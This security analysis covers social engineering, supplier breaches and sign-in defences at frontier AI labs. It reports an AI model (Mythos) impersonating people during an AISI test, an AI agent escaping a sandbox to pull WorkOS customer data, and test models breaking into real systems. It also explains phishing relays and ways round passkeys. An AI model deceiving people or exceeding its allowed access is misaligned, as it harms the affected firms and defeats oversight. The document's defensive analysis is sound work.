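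None of these attempts worked. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI found no resulting harm but thought that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that both developers called for better standards for such tests in response.

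Mythos planned the impersonation fairly competently, from background research to supporting characters, and it did so while pursuing another goal. A state operator who obtained a comparable model without safeguards therefore wouldn't need to write a plan for deceiving people. The test doesn't show what a customer's copy of Mythos would do, because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have and can't yet tell how far the model believed it was in a fictional test.

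The maintainer's refusal is more instructive than a deepfake detector because whoever reviewed the code didn't have to work out whether the contributor was a real person. The code would have been malicious even if a fake identity with a perfect history had submitted it.

### Recruiters with malware

Engineers at frontier labs often hear from recruiters, and a technical test is a normal part of applying for a job. The North Korean campaign known as Contagious Interview exploits this by approaching software developers with fake job offers and then sending them a coding exercise that contains malware. Outside researchers have counted more than 140 victims worldwide, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

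In October 2024, this group opened accounts with Anthropic, which blocked them before the group entered any prompts. Anthropic could therefore only guess that the group wanted help with recruitment messages, interviews and malware. The group has since continued its campaign without those accounts, developing new malware and finding victims.

State services also look for sources on professional networks. The head of MI5, the British security service, said in October 2023 that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online. Language models were much weaker then, and many of the approaches must have predated them, so a government with enough staff could evidently already contact people in large numbers.

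A false recruiter has an advantage over most other impostors because the target has a reason to keep quiet. An engineer who is thinking of leaving probably won't ask the employer's security team to check a job offer.

### Applicants who are somebody else

North Korea also has people apply for remote jobs under false names, mainly to earn money for the state. The FBI estimates the income at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But an applicant who gets the job also gets a company account and a legitimate reason to use it. In January 2025, the FBI warned that some of these workers had copied their employers' code and demanded a ransom for it.

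Anthropic found that such workers used Claude at every stage. It estimates that about 80 per cent of their use was consistent with already having a job and 10 per cent was interview preparation. Anthropic concludes that they could not write basic code or communicate professionally without AI, and that North Korea therefore no longer needs to train each worker for years. In its reconstructed examples, users ask how to use Outlook and what an emoticon means.

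The conclusion may be a little too strong. Anthropic is judging from what people ask Claude, and a competent programmer who hands everything to a model can look much like an incompetent one. But there is good evidence for the weaker claim that AI makes it easier for someone with poor English and modest skills to get and keep a technical job.

| Stage | What AI adds | What a check in person removes |
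|---|---|---|
| Application | A consistent career history, a portfolio, a tailored CV and letter, an altered photograph | Very little; somebody has to contact former employers independently |
| Interview | Rehearsal, answers during coding tests, possibly a different face or voice | The altered face, the hidden help, and any stand-in who doesn't match the identity document |
| Starting work | Little | The accomplice who receives the company laptop on behalf of a worker abroad |
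| Keeping the job | Working code, fluent messages, explanations of office customs | The worker abroad, if the job requires regular attendance |

In July 2024, KnowBe4, a US security training company, reported that it had hired an impostor who passed all its remote checks. It interviewed the applicant four times by video, and the face matched the photograph on the application, which was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check came back clean because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only when its security software detected malware loading on the new employee's laptop. The stolen identity contributed more to the deception than AI, which was used only for the photograph.

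Frontier labs face the same problem. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share offering, said it has been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. Most risks listed in such filings are hypothetical, but this one has already occurred, and Anthropic has strong legal reasons to describe it accurately. The quoted sentence doesn't reveal how many people applied, whether any of them got a job, or whether a government sent them.

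Meeting each new employee in person once and checking an original identity document would defeat most of what AI adds to a false application, for little more than the price of a flight and a hotel room. But it wouldn't stop a spy who applies under their own name and is good at the job. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, and those employees would have passed every identity check under their real identities.

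## Are suppliers and contractors an easier way in?

A lab can meet every new employee in person and still depend on outside firms whose staff it never sees. Those firms are often easier to break into than the lab. Hackers have used them to obtain data about OpenAI's customers and possibly some labs' training methods, and to run malicious code inside OpenAI's systems. In one case, outsiders used an Anthropic model without permission. Nobody has reported that any of these intrusions reached model weights, which most suppliers don't need to access.

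### What each kind of supplier can expose

The table gives a rough judgement based on what such firms normally do. A particular contract may allow more or less.

| Supplier | Data about lab staff | A channel that staff trust | Code on lab machines | Direct access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling and training-data firms | Yes, on the researchers who order the work | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, to rate a model's answers |
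| Cloud and software services | Yes, especially on administrators | Yes, through notices and support tickets | Sometimes | Yes, if they host the model |
| Firms that test models | A little | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Recruiters | Yes, including who wants to leave | Yes | No | No |
| IT support contractors | Yes | Yes, and they may be able to reset accounts | Often | Rarely |
| Open-source maintainers | Little | Some | Yes | Only if the code runs where the models are |
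| Hardware and building services | Some, such as entry records | Yes, in person | Yes, for hardware makers | Possibly, through physical access to servers |

There is much more public evidence about data firms, online services and open-source code than about other suppliers and contractors, but that doesn't mean the others are safe. An IT support contractor who can unlock accounts may be particularly useful to an attacker posing as an engineer, because the attacker only has to convince someone who has never met that engineer. A repair technician has physical access that an attacker can't get by email, but someone has to go there in person, so a language model adds little.

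### Two attacks that began with a deceived person

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to track how people used its website for developers. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to the company's *Our response to a recent security incident*. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the hackers used one of these messages to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems and exported a set of customer data.

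OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites and account identifiers among the data that may have leaked. The hackers got no passwords, chats or payment details. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but did not share the affected data until 25 November, more than two weeks after it detected the campaign. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and warned customers that someone could use the data to deceive them.

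The Mixpanel data covered OpenAI's customers rather than its staff, but it could also help someone deceive the lab. The hackers who wrote to OpenAI employees in 2024 posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem. Someone with the Mixpanel data could do the same with a real customer's name and account identifier, which would match OpenAI's records. Nobody has reported such an attempt.

The attackers in the axios case put far more work into deceiving one person. Axios (unrelated to the news site) is a free software package that many programs use to exchange data over the web. Solar Designer (2026) quoted its lead maintainer's account on a security mailing list. He said that about two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone posing as a company's founder contacted him and invited him to a chat workspace with the company's branding and profiles of its supposed staff.

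He then joined a video meeting with what seemed to be several people. A message in the meeting said something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine. He wrote that the attackers had copied the founder's "likeness", but he didn't say whether the people in the meeting were live impostors, recordings or deepfakes, so the case doesn't show how much AI contributed.

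The attackers published a malicious version of axios at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second one about forty minutes later. When people reported the problem, the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. A second maintainer raised the alarm at 01:38 but, according to Datadog Security Labs, had lower permissions and couldn't revoke the hijacked account's access. The package registry removed both versions at 03:15. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069.

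During those three hours, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The job had access to the certificate that proves a Mac application really comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used it to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware probably hadn't copied the certificate, mainly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway, and found no evidence that anyone had compromised its other systems or its intellectual property.

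The attackers presumably weren't targeting OpenAI in particular. They deceived one maintainer and got code to run inside OpenAI without messaging anyone who worked there, so phishing training for its staff wouldn't have helped.

### How hackers reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. In March 2026, hackers stole data from Mercor after a chain of software compromises. The published accounts do not mention any employee being deceived.

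The chain ran through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe hackers had tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran before each release. LiteLLM downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, and the scanner could read the stored passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The hackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. These versions stayed online for only about forty minutes but were designed to collect the passwords and keys of any system that installed them.

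Mercor was one of thousands of affected companies. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says that it detected the activity quickly, but also that the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March. The intruder therefore kept access for almost a week after the malicious versions had gone offline, which was possible because removing a bad package doesn't cancel the passwords it has already collected.

It is harder to establish what the hackers took. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks that total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures come from the hackers and from court filings, and people selling stolen data have a reason to exaggerate.

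Mercor (2026), which has an obvious interest in playing down the effects, said in June that sensitive information was affected for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It also said the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers work on their own platforms.

The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed how the labs select and label training data, as well as their broader training strategies, which would be the worst outcome for them. Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued, but investigated whether the breach had exposed its own datasets, according to Benzinga. By June, Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which suggests that either the damage was tolerable or the labs had few good alternatives.

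For a spy who wants research methods, a training-data firm like Mercor could be more useful than one engineer's mailbox, because the firm works for several competing labs at once. Nobody has reported that Mercor held any lab's weights. The Next Web reports that Lapsus$ was auctioning the stolen data, so an intelligence service could have bought it through an intermediary without breaking in itself.

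### More supplier attacks since March

OpenAI had another problem with open-source code in May 2026, when malware in TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, infected two employees' devices. The malware got into some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found that the malware had taken only a limited set of credentials and no other information or code. It replaced the certificates for its applications again as a precaution, because the repositories contained those certificates.

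This is probably the deepest of these intrusions into a lab's own systems. The malware searched for passwords, but a state operator with the same access might have searched the source code for training methods first. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property.

In October, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the later breach, the attackers got in through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud provider that hosted its development machines.

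*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the attackers then used their stolen access to reach Fireworks' customers, including Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agents, and some of those records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attackers used these to plant a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. Breaking into Fireworks, a model host, thus gave them a way to run code on software developers' machines. In this account, Fireworks didn't hold Anthropic's weights, and the extension wouldn't have contained them.

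### What stolen data adds to the next attempt

In April 2026, members of an online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026).

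Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The outsiders could use the model but had no reported access to its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut them off, which it couldn't do to someone with a copy of the weights.

The episode makes Mercor's assurance about "very limited" customer impact less comforting, because a small amount of information was apparently enough to help the group misuse access at a different supplier. One member already had credentials, so the group didn't need to deceive anyone, but the same kind of information would also make a deceptive message more convincing.

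Supplier records can show details that public sources mostly lack, such as who has useful access. A software company's customer records may name the person who administers its product at the lab. Messages between a lab and its supplier can also reveal current project names, who approves what, and whether people normally use email or chat. Real projects and the right channel both mattered to participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues, and an attacker could learn both from a supplier's chat archive.

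Such records have leaked from WorkOS, which provides sign-in services to customers including OpenAI and Anthropic (Antipov, 2026, *Компания, которая охраняет вход для OpenAI и Anthropic, сама пустила хакера*). In October 2026, someone retrieved names, addresses, phone numbers and fragments of messages from an internal tool that the company's sales teams used.

The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped a security researcher's test environment, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the agent first got into the tool on 25 October and that WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent retrieved records in bulk. A spy who retrieved the contacts for only two or three customers might not have been noticed. If the records included the labs' contacts, the spy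 could have used them to identify the staff who manage sign-in there.

If Lapsus$ really took three terabytes of Mercor's video interviews and identity documents, it has the voices, faces and papers it needs to impersonate many contractors. Mercor said in June that it had no evidence of fraudulent use.

### Are suppliers really the weaker side?

The security failures were often basic. LiteLLM kept permanent publishing passwords where every step of its release process could read them. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, but it lists round-the-clock monitoring for intruders and regular replacement of passwords among the steps it took after the breach, which suggests it hadn't been doing all of this before. A small company or an unpaid maintainer will usually have fewer security staff than Mercor.

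Sign-in rules can also be weaker at a supplier. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to get into dozens of companies' accounts at Snowflake, which stores data for businesses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* notes that many, if not most, of these accounts required no second sign-in factor. Okta sells sign-in software, so it has a commercial reason to stress this. Some customers also shared the blame because they hadn't connected their Snowflake accounts to their own sign-in systems.

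An attacker can also pick the weakest of many suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 200 suppliers and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real breaches aren't independent, since the LiteLLM attack hit thousands of companies at once. But even a lab whose suppliers are all fairly careful should expect some of them to be breached.

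Most of those failures would give the attacker little, however. Mixpanel could expose contact details but no research, because OpenAI hadn't given it any. If 195 of the 200 suppliers hold nothing important, breaching one of them gains an attacker little unless its records help them write to someone with more access. Firms that host or test models are the worrying exceptions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used the same testing firm, Irregular. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a fault in Irregular's test setup led to models from all three companies breaking into real systems. The break-ins were accidental, but they show that one contractor can work directly with several companies' models.

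The public record probably makes suppliers look somewhat worse, relative to labs, than they are. A supplier whose breach affects many customers has to notify them, and one of them is likely to go public, whereas a lab that loses a research method can keep quiet. The labs also contributed to some of these failures. For example, OpenAI traced the root cause of its axios incident to an error in its own settings that let new, unchecked code run in a sensitive process.

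A supplier is often an easier first target, but it is an easier route to a particular secret only if it holds that secret or has a working connection to it. Suppliers clearly can have this access to customer data and some training methods. For weights, it is mainly limited to the few firms that host them.

### Which supplier controls have worked?

After Mixpanel was breached, OpenAI stopped using it, expanded its security reviews and raised its requirements for all suppliers. A contract can require phishing-resistant authentication or quick notice of a breach. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI's new requirements prevented anything, and an open-source maintainer usually has no contract with the companies that use the code. Contracts may help most by getting breach details to the lab sooner. A lab that waits two weeks to learn what data was stolen can't tell the right people what to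 watch for until then.

The evidence for separate accounts and platforms is somewhat better. Mercor says its customer losses were limited because many customers had kept the work on their own systems. When a lab does this, it controls sign-in, keeps the logs and can remove a contractor at once. This doesn't help if the contractor misuses the account or is a North Korean working under a false name. In the Mythos case, the separate environment seems to have protected Anthropic's own systems but not the model inside it.

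Limited permissions reduce what a thief can do with a stolen account or key. David recommends restricting each supplier's key to the data it needs and to approved networks. A network restriction stops a thief who copies the key and uses it elsewhere, but not one who works from inside the supplier's systems, who is also difficult to detect. At Uber, another Fireworks customer, the attacker used the supplier's valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never went off. Permissions can also be too narrow in an emergency, as the second axios maintainer found, so somebody besides the main account holder needs the power to shut that account down.

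The best evidence concerns how companies install software. A company can pin a package, which means accepting only an exact version it has already checked. LiteLLM's official ready-made installation did this, and its users escaped the attack, according to LiteLLM's notice, quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. A company can also refuse any version less than, say, a day old. The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for forty minutes and the axios ones for about three hours, so a one-day wait would have blocked both.

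OpenAI had neither protection in the process that ran the malicious axios version. It then began introducing a waiting period across the company, but the TanStack malware arrived before the rollout was complete. The two infected devices didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. This is OpenAI's own judgement, not an experimental result, but evidence on supplier security is rarely more direct.

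Verified builds let users check where a package came from. The project's build system signs each release, and users reject anything without a valid signature. The axios attackers bypassed the project's normal process and published straight to the registry, according to Vectra AI's *Breaking down the axios supply chain incident*. Users who insisted on a signed build could therefore have rejected the malicious versions. Neither two-factor sign-in nor the project's secure publishing stopped an attacker using the maintainer's real access, according to daily.dev.

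LiteLLM has since separated the steps of its release process and published digital fingerprints for the versions it has checked (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). A fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a file since the check, but not that the original code was harmless. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer for long enough might slip malicious code into the source and let the genuine build system sign it.

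Waiting a day also delays real security fixes, unless somebody makes an exception. And it works only if other people find the malware in that time. The axios and LiteLLM attackers were noisy and got caught within hours, but a patient state operator could write code that does nothing for a month, and a lab that had waited a day would still install it.

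## Which sign-in methods hold when a person has been deceived?

In Bethany and colleagues' university experiment, about one employee in twenty typed their sign-in details into a page linked from a phishing email. Whether a mistake like that lets an intruder in depends on the sign-in method. Passwords, texted codes, app codes and phone approvals all fail once someone signs in on the wrong page. Passkeys and security keys don't fail this way, however convincing the message was. Attackers therefore look for ways around them, some of which a lab can block much more completely than others.

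### One sign-in through a relay

Suppose the engineer at the invented lab follows a link to a copy of the lab's sign-in page. The copy runs on the attacker's server, which opens the real page at the same time and passes information between the two.

1. The engineer types her name and password into the copy. The attacker's server enters them on the real page, which accepts them and asks for a second proof.
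2. The copy shows her the same request. She types in a code from a text message or an app, or taps "approve" on her phone.
3. The server passes on any code within seconds, before it expires.
4. The real site considers the sign-in complete and sends a session token to whoever is connected to it, which is the attacker's server.

The attacker can now load the token into a browser and read the engineer's mail without signing in. Proofpoint's *Don’t Phish-let Me Down* describes this process and notes that criminals sell it as a service with a point-and-click interface, so an attacker doesn't need much skill.

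A code from an authenticator app changes constantly, but it doesn't protect a person who is tricked into typing it on a fake page. The app and the site calculate the same short number from a shared secret, so a correct number shows that the person has the right phone, but not that they are on the right page. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* does not count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties the code to a particular session. Texted codes have another weakness, since an attacker may be able to get the victim's phone number moved to another SIM card.

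Push approvals fail because the prompt arrives when the engineer expects one. NIST no longer accepts prompts that only ask a person to compare two numbers and approve, since people tend to approve without comparing. Some attackers send prompt after prompt until the victim approves one to make them stop. Requiring the person to type a number from the sign-in page into the phone helps against repeated prompts, but a relay can show the same number on its fake page.

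### How a passkey signs in

Passkeys and security keys follow W3C's web standard, *Web Authentication* (2026). A passkey is a sign-in credential that a phone, a laptop or a security key can hold. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly. The standard's term for whatever holds the credential is "authenticator".

When the engineer registers at the lab's sign-in site, her authenticator creates a key pair for that site alone. It uses the private key to make digital signatures and never sends that key to the site. The lab's server gets the public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so someone who steals the server's list of public keys can't use it to sign in as anyone.

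Later, she signs in as follows:

1. The server sends a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once. W3C's sample code uses 32 random bytes, far too many to guess.
2. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the address of the site that is open. It fills in the address itself, so a fake page can't supply a false one.
3. The engineer touches her security key or unlocks it with a PIN or fingerprint, and the authenticator produces a signature.
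4. The server checks the signature and the contents of the record.

The signature is

signature = Sign(private key, A ‖ H(C))

where C is the browser's record and H(C) is its hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. A is the authenticator's own data, which includes a hash of the site's name and a note of whether the person touched or unlocked the authenticator. The symbol ‖ means that the authenticator joins the two pieces before signing.

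The server uses the stored public key to check the signature. It also has to check that the challenge is the one it just sent, or somebody could replay an old sign-in, and that the address is its own, or another website could pass on a new one. Chromium's *clientDataJSON*, guidance from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives these reasons for the two checks.

### The same relay against a passkey

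The attacker runs the relay again. The server opens the lab's real page, receives a fresh challenge and forwards it to the fake page. The engineer suspects nothing and will follow any instructions on the fake page.

This time her browser stops the attack, because it blocks a page at the fake address from using a key that belongs to the lab's site. The page can request a key for the fake address, but the engineer has never created one. The authenticator is a second barrier because, as WorkOS explains, it uses each key pair only for the site it recorded when it created the pair.

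Even if a faulty browser asked for the signature and the authenticator produced it, the signed record would contain the fake address, and the lab's server would reject it. If the attacker changed the address in the record, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match. Only the private key can produce a new signature, so the attacker never gets a session token.

NIST defines phishing resistance as keeping sign-in secrets from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person signing in. This makes it an unusually good defence against attacks that use AI, because a language model can make the message, the sender's persona and the fake page more convincing, but the sign-in check doesn't depend on whether they fool the person. If the attacker can only relay the sign-in through a fake site, an email that 54 per cent of recipients click gains no more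 access than one that 4 per cent click.

A state might try to attack the site's identity instead. The passkey depends on the site's name, which the browser verifies with a certificate. If a state operator obtained a false certificate for the lab's name and redirected the engineer's internet traffic, her browser would treat the fake site as genuine. For this reason, NIST considers channel binding more secure. It ties the signature to one encrypted connection, whereas a relay needs two, one to the victim and one to the real site. US government identity cards work this way. But an attacker would probably try several easier routes before forging a certificate.

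### What happened at Google and Cloudflare

In early 2017, Google began requiring all its employees to use physical security keys instead of passwords and one-time codes. In July 2018, the company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since the requirement began.

This is impressive for about a year and a half at such an attractive target, but the evidence is limited. Google gave no figure for the period before the keys, so outsiders can't tell how many break-ins they prevented. Its spokesperson also referred only to "reported or confirmed" takeovers, which excludes any that Google didn't notice.

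A 2022 attack on Cloudflare, a US internet infrastructure company, is better evidence because it shows what happened after people were deceived. On 20 July, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, and some of their relatives got them too. The messages linked to a copy of the company's sign-in page at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier.

Cloudflare (2022) reported that three of its employees entered their passwords on a fake login page. The page sent the passwords straight to the attacker and was also designed to collect a code from an authenticator app. The attacker tried to log in to the real site with the correct passwords but couldn't get past the security keys that Cloudflare required for every application.

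Three out of 76 is about 4 per cent, and at that rate nearly 80 people at the invented lab with two thousand staff would have given away their passwords. The attack happened months before ChatGPT was released. The attacker already had a list of employees' phone numbers, and Cloudflare never found out where it came from. Better-written messages might have deceived more people, but the attacker still couldn't have signed in to their accounts.

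At around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. This looks almost like a natural experiment, although the two companies may have differed in more than their sign-in methods. Cloudflare also sells security products and used the incident to promote them. Its failed sign-ins are still fairly strong evidence, because Cloudflare's logs showed that the attackers entered the right password but lacked the key.

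The fake page would also have given anyone who completed the sign-in steps a program that lets an outsider control the computer remotely. Cloudflare found that none of its employees got that far. A security key wouldn't have protected against the program, but Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

### What the recent evidence adds

More recent evidence mostly concerns how attackers respond to passkeys and security keys. Okta found real phishing messages that asked people not to use its phishing-resistant sign-in feature. An attacker would be unlikely to risk such an odd request if the relay could defeat the feature. Okta has a commercial interest in the finding, but the request is hard to explain otherwise.

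The criminal group Scattered Spider specialises in deceiving employees. When the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated its advisory on the group in 2025, it still told organisations to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods. The trade publication Biometric Update reported this, along with an apology from the security company Expel over an apparent bypass of FIDO, the family of standards behind passkeys and security keys. Claims that passkeys have been broken deserve some scepticism, since many describe a way to avoid the passkey check rather than defeat it.

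Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* reports that almost a quarter of the cases its incident response team reviewed from one year involved phishing or social engineering, counting only those where the team had identified how the intruder got in. Most of these intrusions began some other way, such as through a software flaw, and even a perfect sign-in method wouldn't have prevented all the phishing cases.

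Passkeys are becoming more common. Microsoft scheduled a worldwide rollout of prompts to register them for mid-May to late June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). In July, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid issued *CISO Memo 26-05* (CMS, 2026), which requires phishing-resistant sign-in and sets out a process for systems that need an exception. These are signs of adoption, but they don't measure how many attacks the new methods stopped.

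### Ways round the key

Phishing-resistant sign-in only prevents an impostor site from obtaining anything it could use to sign in. Attacks can still succeed if an organisation hasn't fully deployed the method, or if they are of a kind the method isn't designed to prevent.

| Gap | Kind of gap | Main counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a code or push approval | Deployment flaw | Remove weaker methods and issue a spare key |
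| Enrolment of the attacker's key | Deployment flaw | Allow enrolment only in person or from trusted machines |
| Device code phishing | Outside the promise | Turn off this way of signing in |
| Consent to a malicious app | Outside the promise | Limit which apps staff can approve |
| Malware that steals session tokens | Outside the promise | Secure company machines, bound tokens and shorter sessions |

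### When a weaker method still works

In August 2025, Proofpoint demonstrated a relay that bypassed passkeys on Microsoft's sign-in service. The relay made the victim's browser appear unable to use a passkey, so the service showed an error message and a list of other methods. The victim chose one, and the relay captured the session in the usual way.

The passkey worked correctly, but the service accepted a weaker sign-in method in its place. The attack therefore depends on the account having another method. Proofpoint says accounts usually do, because administrators want people to be able to get back in if they lose a key. Giving everybody a security key adds very little protection if a texted code still works.

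Proofpoint had not seen anyone use this trick in a real attack. It suggested that attackers had easier targets and that most lacked the skill, but it thought a state operator could do it. A lab should probably assume that a capable intelligence service can copy a technique a security company has demonstrated publicly.

A lab can counter this by requiring the key for every sign-in and removing all the alternatives. Each person then needs a second key as a spare. A basic key cost $20 in 2018, so two each for two thousand people would have cost $80,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. Account recovery is harder to secure, because an attacker can pretend to be someone who has lost both keys and ask the help desk to restore the account.

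### When the attacker registers a key

A site trusts any public key registered for an account. An attacker who registers one has their own passkey and can sign in whenever they like.

Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who, in 2026, told employees they needed to set up a new passkey. ("Vishing" is phishing by phone, and Entra is Microsoft's sign-in service.) While the employees went through what looked like Microsoft's enrolment process, the attackers registered a different passkey on the employees' real accounts.

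Microsoft's genuine prompts had begun to appear in May, so the attackers' calls about passkeys no longer seemed strange. ThreatLocker, another security company, relays Okta's finding that one in five of Okta's recent warnings to customers involved a phishing address containing the word "passkey". This is a share of warnings, not of successful attacks, but it suggests that the pretext had quickly become popular.

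The attacker presumably has to get into the account with a weaker method, such as a relayed password and code, before registering a key, so an account that already requires a security key would be much harder to attack this way. The risky period is the changeover, when thousands of people expect to enrol and their old sign-in methods still work.

Microsoft advises organisations to accept new passkeys only from trusted locations and devices. In one of W3C's examples, an employer instead posts each person a security key that is already set up and sends a temporary PIN separately. A lab that meets its new employees in person can hand over the key then, so nobody has a reason to enrol because of a phone call.

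### When the engineer approves the wrong thing

Device code phishing bypasses a passkey without a fake sign-in page. It exploits a sign-in method meant for devices such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The device shows a short code, the owner enters it on a phone or computer, and the service signs the device in.

An attacker can request such a code and send it to the engineer with a plausible reason to enter it. She opens the genuine sign-in page and might use her security key correctly. The service then sends the session's tokens to the attacker's device, because that device requested the code. Proofpoint's *Beyond Device Code Phishing* points out that the usual warning signs may be missing because the victim is on the right page.

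The definition of phishing resistance doesn't cover this attack, because no impostor site receives anything. The engineer proves who she is to the real service but misunderstands what she is approving. The wording of the message therefore matters again, and so does a model's ability to improve it.

GTG-20006, the Russian group that used Claude, got in mainly this way. Microsoft reports that a China-based espionage group it calls Storm-1249 has used the technique against senior officials. Criminals can now buy it as a service called EvilTokens. Microsoft also reports that a group called Storm-2372 sent codes to victims' colleagues from accounts it had already taken over. The codes lasted only 15 minutes, so the group had to send several waves.

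Microsoft strongly encourages organisations to block device code sign-in where possible and restrict it otherwise. Offices where staff work on laptops rarely need it. Blocking it may be harder for a lab, because engineers sometimes use device codes to sign in from remote servers that have no browser. The lab could allow the method only for the few people who need it.

Consent phishing works similarly. Many services let people connect outside applications to their accounts, such as a calendar tool that reads appointments. An attacker creates an application, gives it a harmless name and asks the engineer to approve it. If she does, the service gives the application tokens that can open her mail or files, and the application can renew them without asking her again.

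In one campaign that Microsoft investigated, even people who clicked "cancel" on the permissions screen were sent to a relay phishing page. An organisation can limit in advance which applications staff may approve, so that far fewer decisions depend on an engineer reading a permissions screen carefully. Microsoft suggests allowing only applications that the organisation has registered itself, or those from verified publishers that ask for low-risk permissions.

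Messaging apps have a similar weakness because they let people link extra devices to an account. Star Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, sent targets a link to a page with a genuine WhatsApp code that connected the group's device to the target's account. A lab can set sign-in rules for its own services, but not for the private WhatsApp accounts its researchers may use to discuss their work.

### When the attacker already has the session

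A passkey prevents the relay from obtaining a session token, but malware on the engineer's computer can still copy the token after she signs in properly.

Attackers can also steal the token from someone else's computer. Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse describes a criminal case in which a group broke into a software supplier and copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft sign-in tokens, belonging to more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. An engineer's caution and security keys can't prevent the theft of tokens that a supplier holds for her employer.

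Malware may even be able to use the passkey itself. In *Pass the Passkey*, Olshtein (2026) demonstrated attacks on Google's synced passkeys, which people can use on several of their devices. On Windows, malware already on the computer signed in as the victim without the victim doing anything, or extracted all of their synced private keys.

In the simplest attack, the malware couldn't fake the victim entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. Sites that required one of these should have refused the sign-in, but some, including eBay, didn't check properly. eBay fixed the fault after Olshtein reported it. The faulty check was a flaw in how the sites deployed passkeys, but passkeys can't protect against the malware itself.

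The type of passkey still matters. At its highest assurance level, NIST bars synced passkeys and requires a private key that nobody can export from the hardware. It also requires the user to do something at each sign-in, such as press a button, which makes it harder for malware to use the key unnoticed. For staff who can reach model weights or research methods, a physical key seems worth the small inconvenience.

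### Tying access to a machine

An organisation can also require people to sign in from a computer it manages. It installs a certificate on each machine, and the sign-in service checks for that certificate and often checks that the machine is up to date. This would stop many relays even if the engineer had only a password and an app code, because the real site would be connected to the attacker's server, which has no certificate.

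Attackers have responded by trying to add their own machines to the list of registered devices. Since April 2025, Microsoft has seen suspected Russian-linked groups use false meeting invitations to trick victims into authorising the attacker's device. Microsoft advises requiring a strong sign-in before anyone can register a device. Otherwise, the attacker's computer would pass a check meant to admit only the company's own devices.

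Managed machines are also awkward for contractors, who often bring their own laptops and may work for several companies. A lab can lend them a machine or give them access to a remote desktop it controls. Both options cost money and annoy people, but an exception for contractors would leave open the route several attackers used in the previous cases.

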